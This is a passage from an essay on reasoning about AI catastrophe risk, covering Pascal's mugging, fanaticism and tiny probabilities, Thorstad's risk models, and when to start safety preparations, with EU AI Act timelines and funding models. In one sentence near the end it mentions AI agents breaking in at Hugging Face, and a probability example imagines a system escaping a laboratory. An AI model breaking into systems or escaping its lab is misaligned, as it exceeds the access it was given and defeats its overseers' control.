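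The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers, and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. Ten livres are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which gives Pascal an expected 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

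The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and named the original version of Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that the story, unlike Pascal's wager about God, involves no infinite values, so the oddities of infinity can't explain the result.

Pascal's first reaction was sound, because a promise ten times as big is a worse deal if it is more than ten times less likely to come true. The mugger gets round this by asking for a single probability that covers every possible promise, which Pascal should not have given him. This defence works against a stranger who can name any number he likes, but it works less well if there is independent evidence of how much is at stake.

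Balfour retells the story in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, using estimates from research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill and can finish one in time only if someone buys another pint. Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the pint has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving humanity. But if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, about ten quadrillion people could live on it, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct later anyway, but the £2 pint would still save a tenth of a life in expectation.

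Balfour's stranger then warns Pascal that he can face the same problem without a mugger. If he drives to one supermarket, he might collide with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If he shops at the other, its bright orange packaging might put some future leader in an aggressive mood. Pascal hopes that such possibilities cancel out, as Ord and colleagues say they do when someone drops a pencil. The stranger replies that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that with ten quadrillion lives at stake, even the smallest difference is enough to decide where he should shop.

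This objection is serious because someone who maximises expected value and thinks the future could be enormous can't dismiss any possibility, however flimsy. They would choose where to shop and what to do with their life based on guesses made up on the spot, and a slightly different guess would reverse the decision. If the case for AI safety relies on this reasoning, anyone could defeat it by inventing a story with higher stakes.

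*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two discuss how far this would protect him. It should help somewhat, because when a calculation tells someone to hand their wallet to a stranger, an error in the calculation is a much likelier explanation than magic. But allowing for error can't reduce the probability that the mugger is telling the truth to zero, and the mugger can always offer more.

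### A 1% risk, a one in a billion risk and a small contribution

"Small chance" can mean very different things. Someone might think superintelligence has a 1% chance of destroying humanity, or a one in a billion chance. Or they might think the risk is 1% but that their own work would change it by only a tiny amount.

A 1% chance of serious harm is more than enough to warrant care, but people often ignore it. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) cites a study in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk at all. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These reactions are a poor guide to what matters, because a surgeon who performs the operation on 1,000 patients should expect to harm about ten of them.

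Across 330 million Americans, a one in a billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of a third of a life, worth about $3.3 million at $10 million a life. If ten quadrillion future people count too, the expected loss is 10 million lives. So anyone who wants to spend billions of dollars on a risk this small has to count people who don't exist yet and rely on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

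A small contribution to reducing a sizeable risk is much more ordinary. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and 5,000 researchers would together reduce it to 0.9%. On average, each researcher lowers the risk by one in five million. With 8 billion people alive, even this small reduction saves an expected 1,600 lives.

The EA Forum page compares this kind of work to voting. Suppose a voter has a one in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would make each of 330 million people $100 better off. The vote is worth $3,300 to the country in expectation, though it will almost certainly not change the result. Ordinary safety work also involves small individual chances of making a difference, and it isn't usually considered a Pascal's mugging. If 200 engineers cut a nuclear reactor's chance of disaster from two in 1,000 to one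 in 1,000, each lowers it by an average of one in 200,000.

It helps to add up the contributions of everyone in the same position. If all 200 engineers stayed at home, the reactor would be twice as dangerous. If everyone in the world bought a pint for Balfour's stranger, the chance of saving humanity would still be about one in a quadrillion. A general rule of ignoring tiny contributions would therefore do no harm in the stranger's case, but it would leave the reactor without engineers.

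The comparison with voting shows that one person's contribution can be tiny and still worthwhile, but not that the field as a whole achieves enough. Voters as a group are certain to decide the election, whereas the 5,000 researchers as a group have only a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Pollsters can also estimate how close an election will be, but the claim that the researchers would remove a tenth of the risk is a guess. If they would remove only a billionth of it, the whole field would be in much the same position as the man with the pint.

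### The devil's offers

One way to avoid the mugging is to stop following expected value when probabilities get very small, but this is hard to do without accepting something else that seems absurd.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Most people would accept. He then offers 100 years, and keeps making similar offers. Each trade multiplies the number of years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999, which gives the chances in the table.

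| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Suppose someone who would otherwise die tonight is offered a series of trades, each of which slightly lowers their chance of surviving but greatly lengthens their life if they do. Every trade looks like an improvement, but someone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory ranks any sure gain below a tiny chance of some large enough gain. Under a timid theory, in some cases no increase in the prize, however large, outweighs a slightly lower chance of winning it. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B, and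 B above C, without ranking A above C.

Timidity has strange consequences, though it may sound like common sense. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid theory might hold that this is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large. Now suppose an engineer modifies the machine so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99 times out of 100 and 999 people the other time. That is clearly better, and a second change that raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998 is better again. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves nobody. The timid theory implies that this machine is no better than the original, even though every change improved it.

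The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how valuable the world can be. But then the value of helping people here depends on how close the world already is to the limit. If enough wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost no value. Wilkinson similarly objects that a charity would have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help, which seems ridiculous.

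Recklessness leads to conclusions that are just as uncomfortable. In the St Petersburg gamble, the prize is 2 units of value with a probability of one half, 4 with a probability of one quarter, 8 with a probability of one eighth, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Every prize is finite, so a ticket is worth more than anything it can win, and a player should always want to swap their winnings for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, given very weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward.

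### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson calls the reckless view fanaticism and defends it. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets and save one life for certain, or fund research that has a tiny chance, possibly as low as 1 in 10^100, of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the distant future. Wilkinson's own intuition is that the donor should save the life, but he argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

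He thinks opponents could accept refusing one of the devil's trades, but he also poses a harder dilemma. Suppose a one in a billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than some modest good received for certain. If the long shot would still beat a small enough sure good, then multiplying every prize by the same number can change how two gambles rank, although the structure of the choice is the same. If it would beat no sure good, however small, then there must be two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, such that an astronomical prize at the lower probability is no better than a minute prize at the higher one.

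Wilkinson makes a good case that denying fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, but his gambles have known probabilities, unlike Pascal's mugging. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that part of our resistance to reckless bets comes from sensible worries about bad evidence, faulty reasoning and being tricked. Someone could accept fanaticism for perfectly specified gambles and still refuse to give the mugger their wallet, because they have no good reason to think that handing it over is more likely to bring a reward than keeping it.

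Another option is to leave the puzzle unsolved. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that it isn't irrational to use decision theory when it helps and set it aside when it leads to paradox. Humans managed without it for nearly all of their history. The post's advice is reasonable in practice, but it leaves people to judge for themselves when decision theory has failed. A 10% risk of human extinction also involves a huge value, and applying decision theory to it doesn't lead to obviously absurd conclusions.

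### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. Smith argues that people have limited time and computing power, so any decision rule has to tolerate small errors, including the error of treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance should then apply to the new threshold, so people could ignore probabilities twice as large, then three times as large, and eventually probabilities of any size.

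Monton argues that maximising expected value works well only over many repeated gambles, and nobody lives long enough to repeat a very long shot often enough to win. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so their long shots can succeed collectively. This is persuasive for voting and reactor safety, but less so for a chance of 1 in 10^100. If 8 billion people each made one such bet every second for a billion years, they would make about 10^26 bets and almost certainly lose them all. Wilkinson notes that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but that is a speculative basis for choosing a charity.

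A threshold also makes the decision depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, made up of 10,000 different scenarios with a probability of one in a million each. In one, a system escapes from a particular laboratory on a particular day. In another, it escapes a day later. Someone who ignores everything below one in 100,000 should ignore every one of these scenarios, and therefore the whole 1% risk, but should take the same danger seriously if it is described as a single event.

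Beckstead and Thomas offer a fix they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the most extreme ones at each end, except to break ties. The threshold for ignoring outcomes applies to their combined probability at each end, so dividing a catastrophe into 10,000 versions makes no difference.

Tail discounting also preserves the value of small contributions. If extinction has a probability of 1%, it is far too likely to be discounted as an extreme outcome, so a researcher's work still has value if it lowers that probability by one in five million. The work would be ruled out only if the threshold applied to the probability that this one researcher makes the difference, but that standard would also rule out voting.

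Beckstead and Thomas still reject tail discounting, because it makes far too much depend on which side of the threshold a probability falls. Under tail discounting, a chance of creating an astronomical number of good lives is no better than a chance of creating one good life if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is just above it. Tail discounting also still allows some long shots. With a threshold of 0.001%, a large enough prize justifies a bet with a 0.0011% chance of success.

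The table shows what these theories imply for a danger that would kill everyone and prevent a vast future. It uses 0.001% as the threshold.

| Theory | 10% risk | 1% risk | 0.0001% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Counts in full | Counts in full | Can outweigh any finite cost if the future is large enough |
| Timid, with a limit on value | Counts | Counts | Counts, but the future can add only so much |
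| Timid, with a threshold | Counts | Counts | Matters only for breaking ties |
| Non-transitive | Counts | Counts | May lose to a sure benefit, despite a chain of trades leading to it |

The theories disagree only about the last column. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe can decide to take precautions without settling that dispute, because nobody in it proposes ignoring probabilities as high as 1%.

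Someone who puts the risk at 0.0001%, or one in a million, has to decide whether acting on such a small chance is a mistake, unless allowing for a possible error in their own reasoning already raises their estimate above the threshold.

Even a one in a million chance of extinction is odd to ignore. For 330 million Americans, it means an expected 330 deaths, the same number as from a pollutant that gives each of them a separate one in a million chance of dying. A rule that gives little weight to outcomes below some probability threshold would count the pollutant in full, because it is almost certain to kill some people, but would count the extinction risk for almost nothing, because it is almost certain to kill nobody.

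### Does a vast future make high risks more urgent?

The ten quadrillion people in Balfour's story matter only if extinction is bad because it prevents future lives. On the totalist view, which Wilkinson assumes, the value of the world is the total value of all the lives that ever exist, so each good future life adds as much as a similar life today. Other people think it isn't bad if a person never comes into existence, because nobody is there to lose anything. For them, extinction is bad mainly because it harms people who are already alive.

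Totalists often conclude that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, and even more valuable if the risk is high. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad accepts totalism for the sake of argument and shows that the second conclusion doesn't follow.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones:

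v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v ÷ r

Suppose a precaution reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving rises by f × r. The precaution is therefore worth

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The r cancels out because a higher risk gives a precaution more danger to remove but also shortens the future that survivors can expect. If the risk is 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries of value. If the risk is 2% a century, the same cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries of value. The gain is a tenth of a century's value either way. Even removing all of this century's risk can't be worth more than v.

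Comparing equal reductions in percentage points, which critics might consider fairer, makes things worse for pessimists. Lowering the risk by 1 percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk starts at 20%, and 0.5v if it starts at 2%.

In the full paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad finds that a higher risk still makes the precaution less valuable under more generous assumptions. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50v when the risk is 0.2% a century and 0.5v when it is 20%, where v is the value of the first century. If every century has the same value but the precaution cuts the risk by a tenth in this and every future century, it is worth only five ninths of v at a risk of 20%.

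This is a strong argument against assuming both a constant high risk and an astronomical future, but not against protecting people alive today. In the simple model, f × r × v of the gain comes in this century and the remaining f × (1 − r) × v comes later. At a risk of 20%, a fifth of the gain comes this century, but at 0.1% only a thousandth does. Assuming a higher risk therefore leaves the total gain unchanged but increases the part that doesn't depend on later generations. Thorstad accepts that some precautions may be worth their cost for the sake of present people alone, and says his argument does little to challenge them.

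### Could the danger be temporary?

The argument changes if the risk will fall. Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls this the time of perils hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, humanity faces high risks for a few centuries because its technology has become dangerous, then enters a long period of safety if it survives. If so, reducing today's risk is much more valuable, because survival leads to a long future.

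The table gives Thorstad's results for a precaution that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. Each figure is the value of the precaution in centuries of human life.

| Risk per century after the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The precaution is extremely valuable only if the danger is short and the world becomes very safe afterwards. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. Working hard to survive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be better off enjoying the time they have left.

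Pessimism does strengthen the case for precautions if the dangerous period is short enough. If humanity faces one dangerous century followed by lasting safety, nearly all of a precaution's value comes from raising the chance of reaching the safe period, and that value is proportional to the risk r. Cutting a 10% risk by a tenth is then worth about ten times as much as cutting a 1% risk by a tenth. This may be a better model of superintelligence than a constant risk if the main danger comes from a single transition.

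Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they don't explain how this would reduce the risk by the enormous factor required. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written on AI and economic growth, argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to leave global safety to one another. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars probably couldn't stop a superintelligence that could take over the Earth. Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

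Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper to answer. That is a large omission when the subject is superintelligence. Chappell thinks AI that safely does what people want might improve humanity's defences more than its weapons, for instance by detecting threats much better than any police force can, though he recognises that it would need strong protections against abuse. He also thinks humanity might eventually spread so widely through space that no disaster could reach everyone.

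Chappell argues that nobody should be confident that both outcomes are impossible, though he doesn't claim that either is likely. A careful person should therefore give some weight to a future in which the risk falls, and even a small weight is enough to change the result. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk will stay at 20% a century for two centuries and then fall to 0.1%, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v in the first case and 0.1v in the second, which averages about 1.7v. That is about 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

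This calculation is reasonable when the probability is 10%. But suppose someone gives a one in a million chance to a future in which the danger lasts two centuries and humanity then survives for 10 million centuries, or a billion years. The precaution would be worth about 160,000v in that future, which adds 0.16v to the average, more than the 0.1v from the case where the risk stays constant. The calculation is then another mugging, because an unlikely future dominates it only by containing so many people. Chappell himself rejects putting nearly all of the world's resources into reducing existential risk. He sees the common-sense dislike of fanaticism as a sensible reluctance to stake everything on one view when so much is uncertain.

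### Which arguments for urgency are affected?

Chappell's basic argument is that a 1% chance of a technology arriving within a decade that humanity might not survive deserves urgent investigation. Neither this argument nor the cost-benefit case, which counts only present lives, depends on a tiny probability or a vast future. Both can hold even if fanaticism is false, future generations don't matter and Thorstad is right about the long-term risk, though they can fail for other reasons, such as a lack of useful precautions.

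A person who works on AI safety, or donates to it, is acting on a tiny probability of making a difference. This doesn't require fanaticism, provided the field as a whole has a reasonable chance of reducing a sizeable risk. But if the risk is 1% and the entire field would remove only a millionth of it, the field would save about 80 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. To justify spending billions of dollars on that, someone would have to appeal to the value of future generations and accept an overall chance of success of one in 100 million.

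Vasco Grilo's estimate of a one in ten million chance of extinction in the next decade leads to a similar result. It implies an expected loss of 800 lives worldwide, which could justify some research but not a major international effort. To persuade him that a major effort is needed, someone would have to show that his estimate is too low or ask him to give great weight to a tiny chance of losing an enormous future. The objection to Pascal's mugging gives him good reason to resist the second argument.

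The claim that reducing the risk from AI is astronomically more important than reducing poverty requires two strong assumptions. Future people must count for a great deal, and humanity must have a real chance of becoming very safe soon after the present danger. Someone who makes this claim is being fanatical if they put the chance of such safety at one in a billion, but not if they put it at 10%.

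## Why prepare now and not when superintelligence is nearer?

Whether to start preparing for superintelligence now or later depends on how long the preparations take and how likely superintelligence is to arrive before they are finished. Someone who thinks the risk deserves a serious effort could still prefer to wait, because in ten or twenty years people will know much more about the technology and may have more money to spend on making it safe.

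### What a delay costs

A delay does damage only if superintelligence arrives after an immediate start would have been ready and before a later one is. For a preparation that takes L years and starts d years from now instead of today, the cost of the delay is

the probability that L < T ≤ L + d

where T is the number of years until superintelligence arrives.

Ord's broad forecast gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within 5 years, 50% within 12 and 90% within 100. Transformative AI might come before superintelligence, but it is a sensible deadline for most plans. In the Forethought essay, Ord says he chose it because its upheavals are likely to disrupt any plan that would produce results only after it arrives. Interpolating between his figures on a logarithmic scale of years gives about a 44% chance within ten years and 54% within fifteen. A ten-year programme therefore has about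 a 44% chance of finishing too late if it starts now, and 54% if it starts in five years. The table shows the chances for other lead times.

| Lead time | Too late with a start now | Too late with a start in five years | Cost of the delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | 36% | 26 |
| 5 years | 20% | 44% | 24 |
| 7 years | 32% | 50% | 18 |
| 10 years | 44% | 54% | 10 |
| 20 years | 60% | 64% | 4 |
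| 30 years | 67% | 70% | 3 |

The change in the risk of catastrophe is these percentage points multiplied by the conditional risk and by the share of that risk the programme would remove. With the illustrative values used earlier, 5% and 10%, delaying the ten-year programme raises the risk of catastrophe by about one in 2,000.

A five-year delay would do the most harm to preparations that take three to five years, because Ord thinks transformative AI is more likely to arrive in any one of the next dozen years than in any one year after that. The same delay would make little difference to a thirty-year programme, which would probably finish too late whenever it started.

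Other forecasts give very different results. If someone gives superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving within ten years and a 3% chance within fifteen, delaying a ten-year programme by five years lowers its chance of finishing in time by only 1 percentage point. If someone else gives it a 90% chance within ten years, the delay can't lower that chance by more than 10 points, because the programme would probably be too late even if it started today. If she gives it a 95% chance within fifteen years, the delay lowers it by 5 points. She expects superintelligence much sooner than Ord does, but she has less reason to hurry with this programme and should work on something that takes a year instead.

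The median date is a poor guide to urgency. A forecaster who is certain that superintelligence will arrive in exactly 12 years has the same median as Ord. On that forecast, a ten-year programme is sure to be ready in time if it starts now and sure to be late if it starts in five years. The delay reduces the chance of being ready by 100 percentage points, compared with 10 on Ord's forecast.

The formula also assumes that a programme is useless until it is complete, which is too strict for most research. If the benefit instead builds up steadily over the ten years, a five-year delay loses about 21% of the full benefit on Ord's figures. This is twice the earlier loss because the delay also leaves people with less to use if AI arrives before the programme is complete.

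### How long preparations take

The European Union's AI Act shows how slow legislation can be. The European Commission had been publishing policy papers on AI since 2018, according to *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2024). The national governments agreed their position in December 2022, the Parliament agreed its own in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal that December. The law entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties start later.

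The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules for many high-risk AI systems begin to apply, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The first date is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act, and the second is more than seven years after.

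The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) attributes the postponement largely to late technical standards and guidance. The Commission had asked the standards bodies in May 2023 to finish by April 2025, but the work continued into 2026. Several countries had not appointed all their supervisory authorities a year after the deadline for doing so. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before many of the high-risk duties had been due to apply.

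Parts of the Act moved faster. Its first bans applied in February 2025, less than four years after the proposal, and its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, applied that August. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on these models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and the Parliament and national governments added the chapter during negotiations. The early work was still useful, even though it began before anyone knew which systems would be important, because lawmakers already had a bill they could change.

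An existing law can also shorten later preparations. The EU needed only about nine months to pass the amendments. They include a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which will apply from December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission proposed the amending law. A law about superintelligence may take longer, because regulating the most valuable systems of large companies is probably harder than postponing duties and banning something almost everyone abhors. If such a law took seven years, Ord's figures imply that waiting five years to propose it would raise the chance that it comes too late from 32% to 50%.

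Research fields can take even longer. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied how long ten academic fields, each aiming to develop a technology such as fusion power, quantum computing or AI, took to become self-sustaining, meaning able to attract money and researchers without relying on a small group of people or funders. Eight became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. Genetic circuits took 5 years and clean meat took 63. The other two were still not self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years.

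Snodin warns that the choice of fields may have favoured large, slow-growing ones, and that deciding when a field became self-sustaining requires judgement. Growth can also be sudden. Snodin and Kinniment judge that quantum computing was not self-sustaining in 1993 but was by 1996, soon after Shor's algorithm led the US government to see the technology as strategically important.

Funders may be able to speed up the growth of a field. Open Philanthropy studied the early growth of fields and movements such as bioethics, cryonics and American environmentalism, and concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work.

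Research on AI risk can now build on earlier work. Ord recalls not knowing what the researcher Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met ten years ago. Dafoe was trying to found the field, which now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice. If its founders had waited until governments were interested, governments would have had far fewer people to ask.

### The case for waiting

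Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is the best-known argument for leaving the problem to later generations. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, explained it in 2015 in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said overpopulation might become a terrible problem on Mars in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant. At a 2016 conference, he said he didn't object to people starting committees to study the question, but didn't want to be on one (Fortune, 2016).

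Ng thought human-level AI was far off because he believed it needed very different algorithms. His evidence was that translation systems had already read far more English and Chinese text than any person could, yet translated much worse than people who had read only a fraction of it. Machine translation has improved enormously since then, although language models still learn from far more text than any human reads. More importantly, few of today's forecasters expect human-level AI to take hundreds of years.

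The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), argues that when to start worrying about a problem depends on both when it will occur and how long it will take to solve. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, we would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because we can't say in advance how long the work would take.

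That last reason is important. If we knew that deflecting the asteroid took exactly ten years, the project could wait until the 2050s. But suppose there is a 90% chance that it takes 20 years and a 10% chance that it takes 40. A project that starts in 2026 would be in time either way, while one that starts in 2036 would have a 10% chance of finishing too late. With superintelligence, people are unsure of both the lead time and the arrival date.

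Russell also thinks Ng's Mars analogy is flawed. Nobody is trying to move billions of people there, but companies and governments are putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He says a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat.

Russell's two analogies answer the claim that the danger is too remote well, but they are weaker against Ng's other point, that he doesn't know how to work on it. Engineers know what an asteroid is and that people on Mars will need oxygen, but they don't know what a superintelligent system will look like. Russell does suggest working on a different design to replace AI that pursues a fixed objective. Researchers also now have real misbehaviour to study, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. Lessons from today's systems may still not apply to very different ones.

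In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord made a more careful version of this case for waiting. He compares people's view of the future to nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its shape and what would help. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer might then learn that other risks were more important, that policy would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

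Ord thought some work shouldn't wait, because it is worth more the earlier it happens. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it should find out before it has gone far. A degree is worth more early in a career, when there are more years left to use it. Recruitment can compound, and Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. He warned, though, that growing too fast could change the movement's values or make it collapse. He guessed that work on growth and direction could be worth ten times as much in 2014 as later. If both guesses were right, an hour of it was worth at least a hundred hours of specific research.

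Research may also need to start early if it involves a long series of steps that must be done in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Adding more people at the end won't help much. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He also accepted that some early research was useful for finding out whether the risk was credible, and for attracting academics and donors.

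In 2014, Ord advised spending about a decade mainly on growth and direction, then shifting towards research on specific risks, and that decade is now over. At the time, a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, which left about 25 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038. The two milestones aren't identical, but the expected date has hardly moved, and twelve of those years have passed. By his own reasoning, the case for postponing research on specific risks is now much weaker.

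Money is easier to save for later than researchers' time. At a real return of 3% a year, savings double in about 23 years, so a funder who waits that long could pay for twice as much work. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how much funders should hold back. In the model, a funder chooses each year how much to spend on safety research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. More research and influence raise the chance that AGI goes well, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The best spending schedule is the one with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI.

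They recommend spending faster than funders concerned about AI were in 2022, when those funders spent at most 3% of their capital a year. If making AGI safe is moderately difficult, the best rate for the rest of the 2020s is about 30% a year for a median AGI arrival date of 2030, 12% for 2040 and 10% for 2050. Saving makes most sense if the problem is hard and AGI is probably decades away, because a funder may then need to build up a lot of money to reach the level of spending at which extra money helps most. In that case, the best rate is only about 5%.

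These percentages rest on guesses, including how fast the money grows. Cook and Corlouer assumed growth of 20% a year, falling to 8.5% over the next decade. They found that slower growth lowered the best rate of spending, though it stayed above the actual rate at the time. They also admit that their model handles research by outsiders poorly, which is a serious weakness for long timelines, since a funder has more reason to wait if other people will do much of the work anyway. Savings can also disappear. The FTX Foundation, which Cook and Corlouer named as one of the field's important funders, collapsed within weeks of their publication when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

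### Will there be enough warning?

Waiting would be safe if people could rely on a clear warning at least L years before superintelligence arrived, but Ord thinks this is very unlikely. In the Forethought essay, he argues that people won't know when transformative AI is coming until it is almost here, leaving time for only the most hurried responses.

Suppose a government starts a ten-year programme only after a clear warning, and there is a 30% chance, whenever AI arrives, that the warning comes ten years ahead. On Ord's figures, a programme started now would be ready in time in 56% of cases, while one that waited for the warning would be ready in about 17%.

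A shorter warning would still be useful. Cook and Corlouer call it a "fire alarm" and assume that funders who hear it learn exactly when AGI will arrive. In their model, the expected outcome improves by 36% if the alarm lets funders spend a tenth of their money in the last six months before AGI, and by 56% if it lets them spend a fifth in the last year. Expecting an alarm also raises the best rate of spending before it sounds. So the chance of a warning is a good reason to have an emergency plan, but it doesn't necessarily justify holding back earlier work.

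People may not agree on when AGI is near, because it has no sharp boundary. A February 2026 article in Nature argued that the best current systems already count as AGI, though Ord uses a stricter standard. If a government promises to act when AGI is near, it may spend the last years it has to prepare arguing about whether that time has come.

The passage of time provides some evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, but less than one might hope. If it has not arrived by 2031, someone who started with Ord's forecast and has learned nothing else should rule out the first five years and scale up the remaining probabilities. They would then put the chance that a new ten-year programme will be too late at about 43%, almost exactly what it is today. If waiting five years seemed reasonable in 2026, it will seem just as reasonable in 2031, and the programme may never start.

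Uncertainty can also tempt officials to plan for whichever date suits them. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Because the experts find it credible that it won't erupt, the mayor carries on as if it won't. This is irresponsible, but a minister could easily do the same with a forecast that ranges from 3 years to 100.

### Which arrival dates should people prepare for?

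If superintelligence could arrive in almost any year, nobody can prepare equally well for every year. One way to compare the years is to multiply the probability of arrival in each by the chance that preparatory work will be ready by then and by how much influence that work would have if ready.

For example, suppose a quick project would help only if AI arrives within five years, and has an 80% chance of being ready in time. On Ord's figures, its chance of helping is 20% × 80%, or 16%, before allowing for influence. A ten-year programme is ready in time in 56% of cases, so the quick project is better only if early arrival offers more than 3.5 times as much influence as later arrival.

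Planning only for the most likely period would be a mistake. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that AI matches the top human experts at nearly everything during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Someone who prepared only for the next term would be ignoring the 65% chance that this happens earlier or later.

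Ord applies this reasoning to his own work. After writing a book on existential risk, he thought it was too late for another to have any effect. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and influence people, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving by then at only one in five, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. For someone who puts that chance at 50%, it would keep only half.

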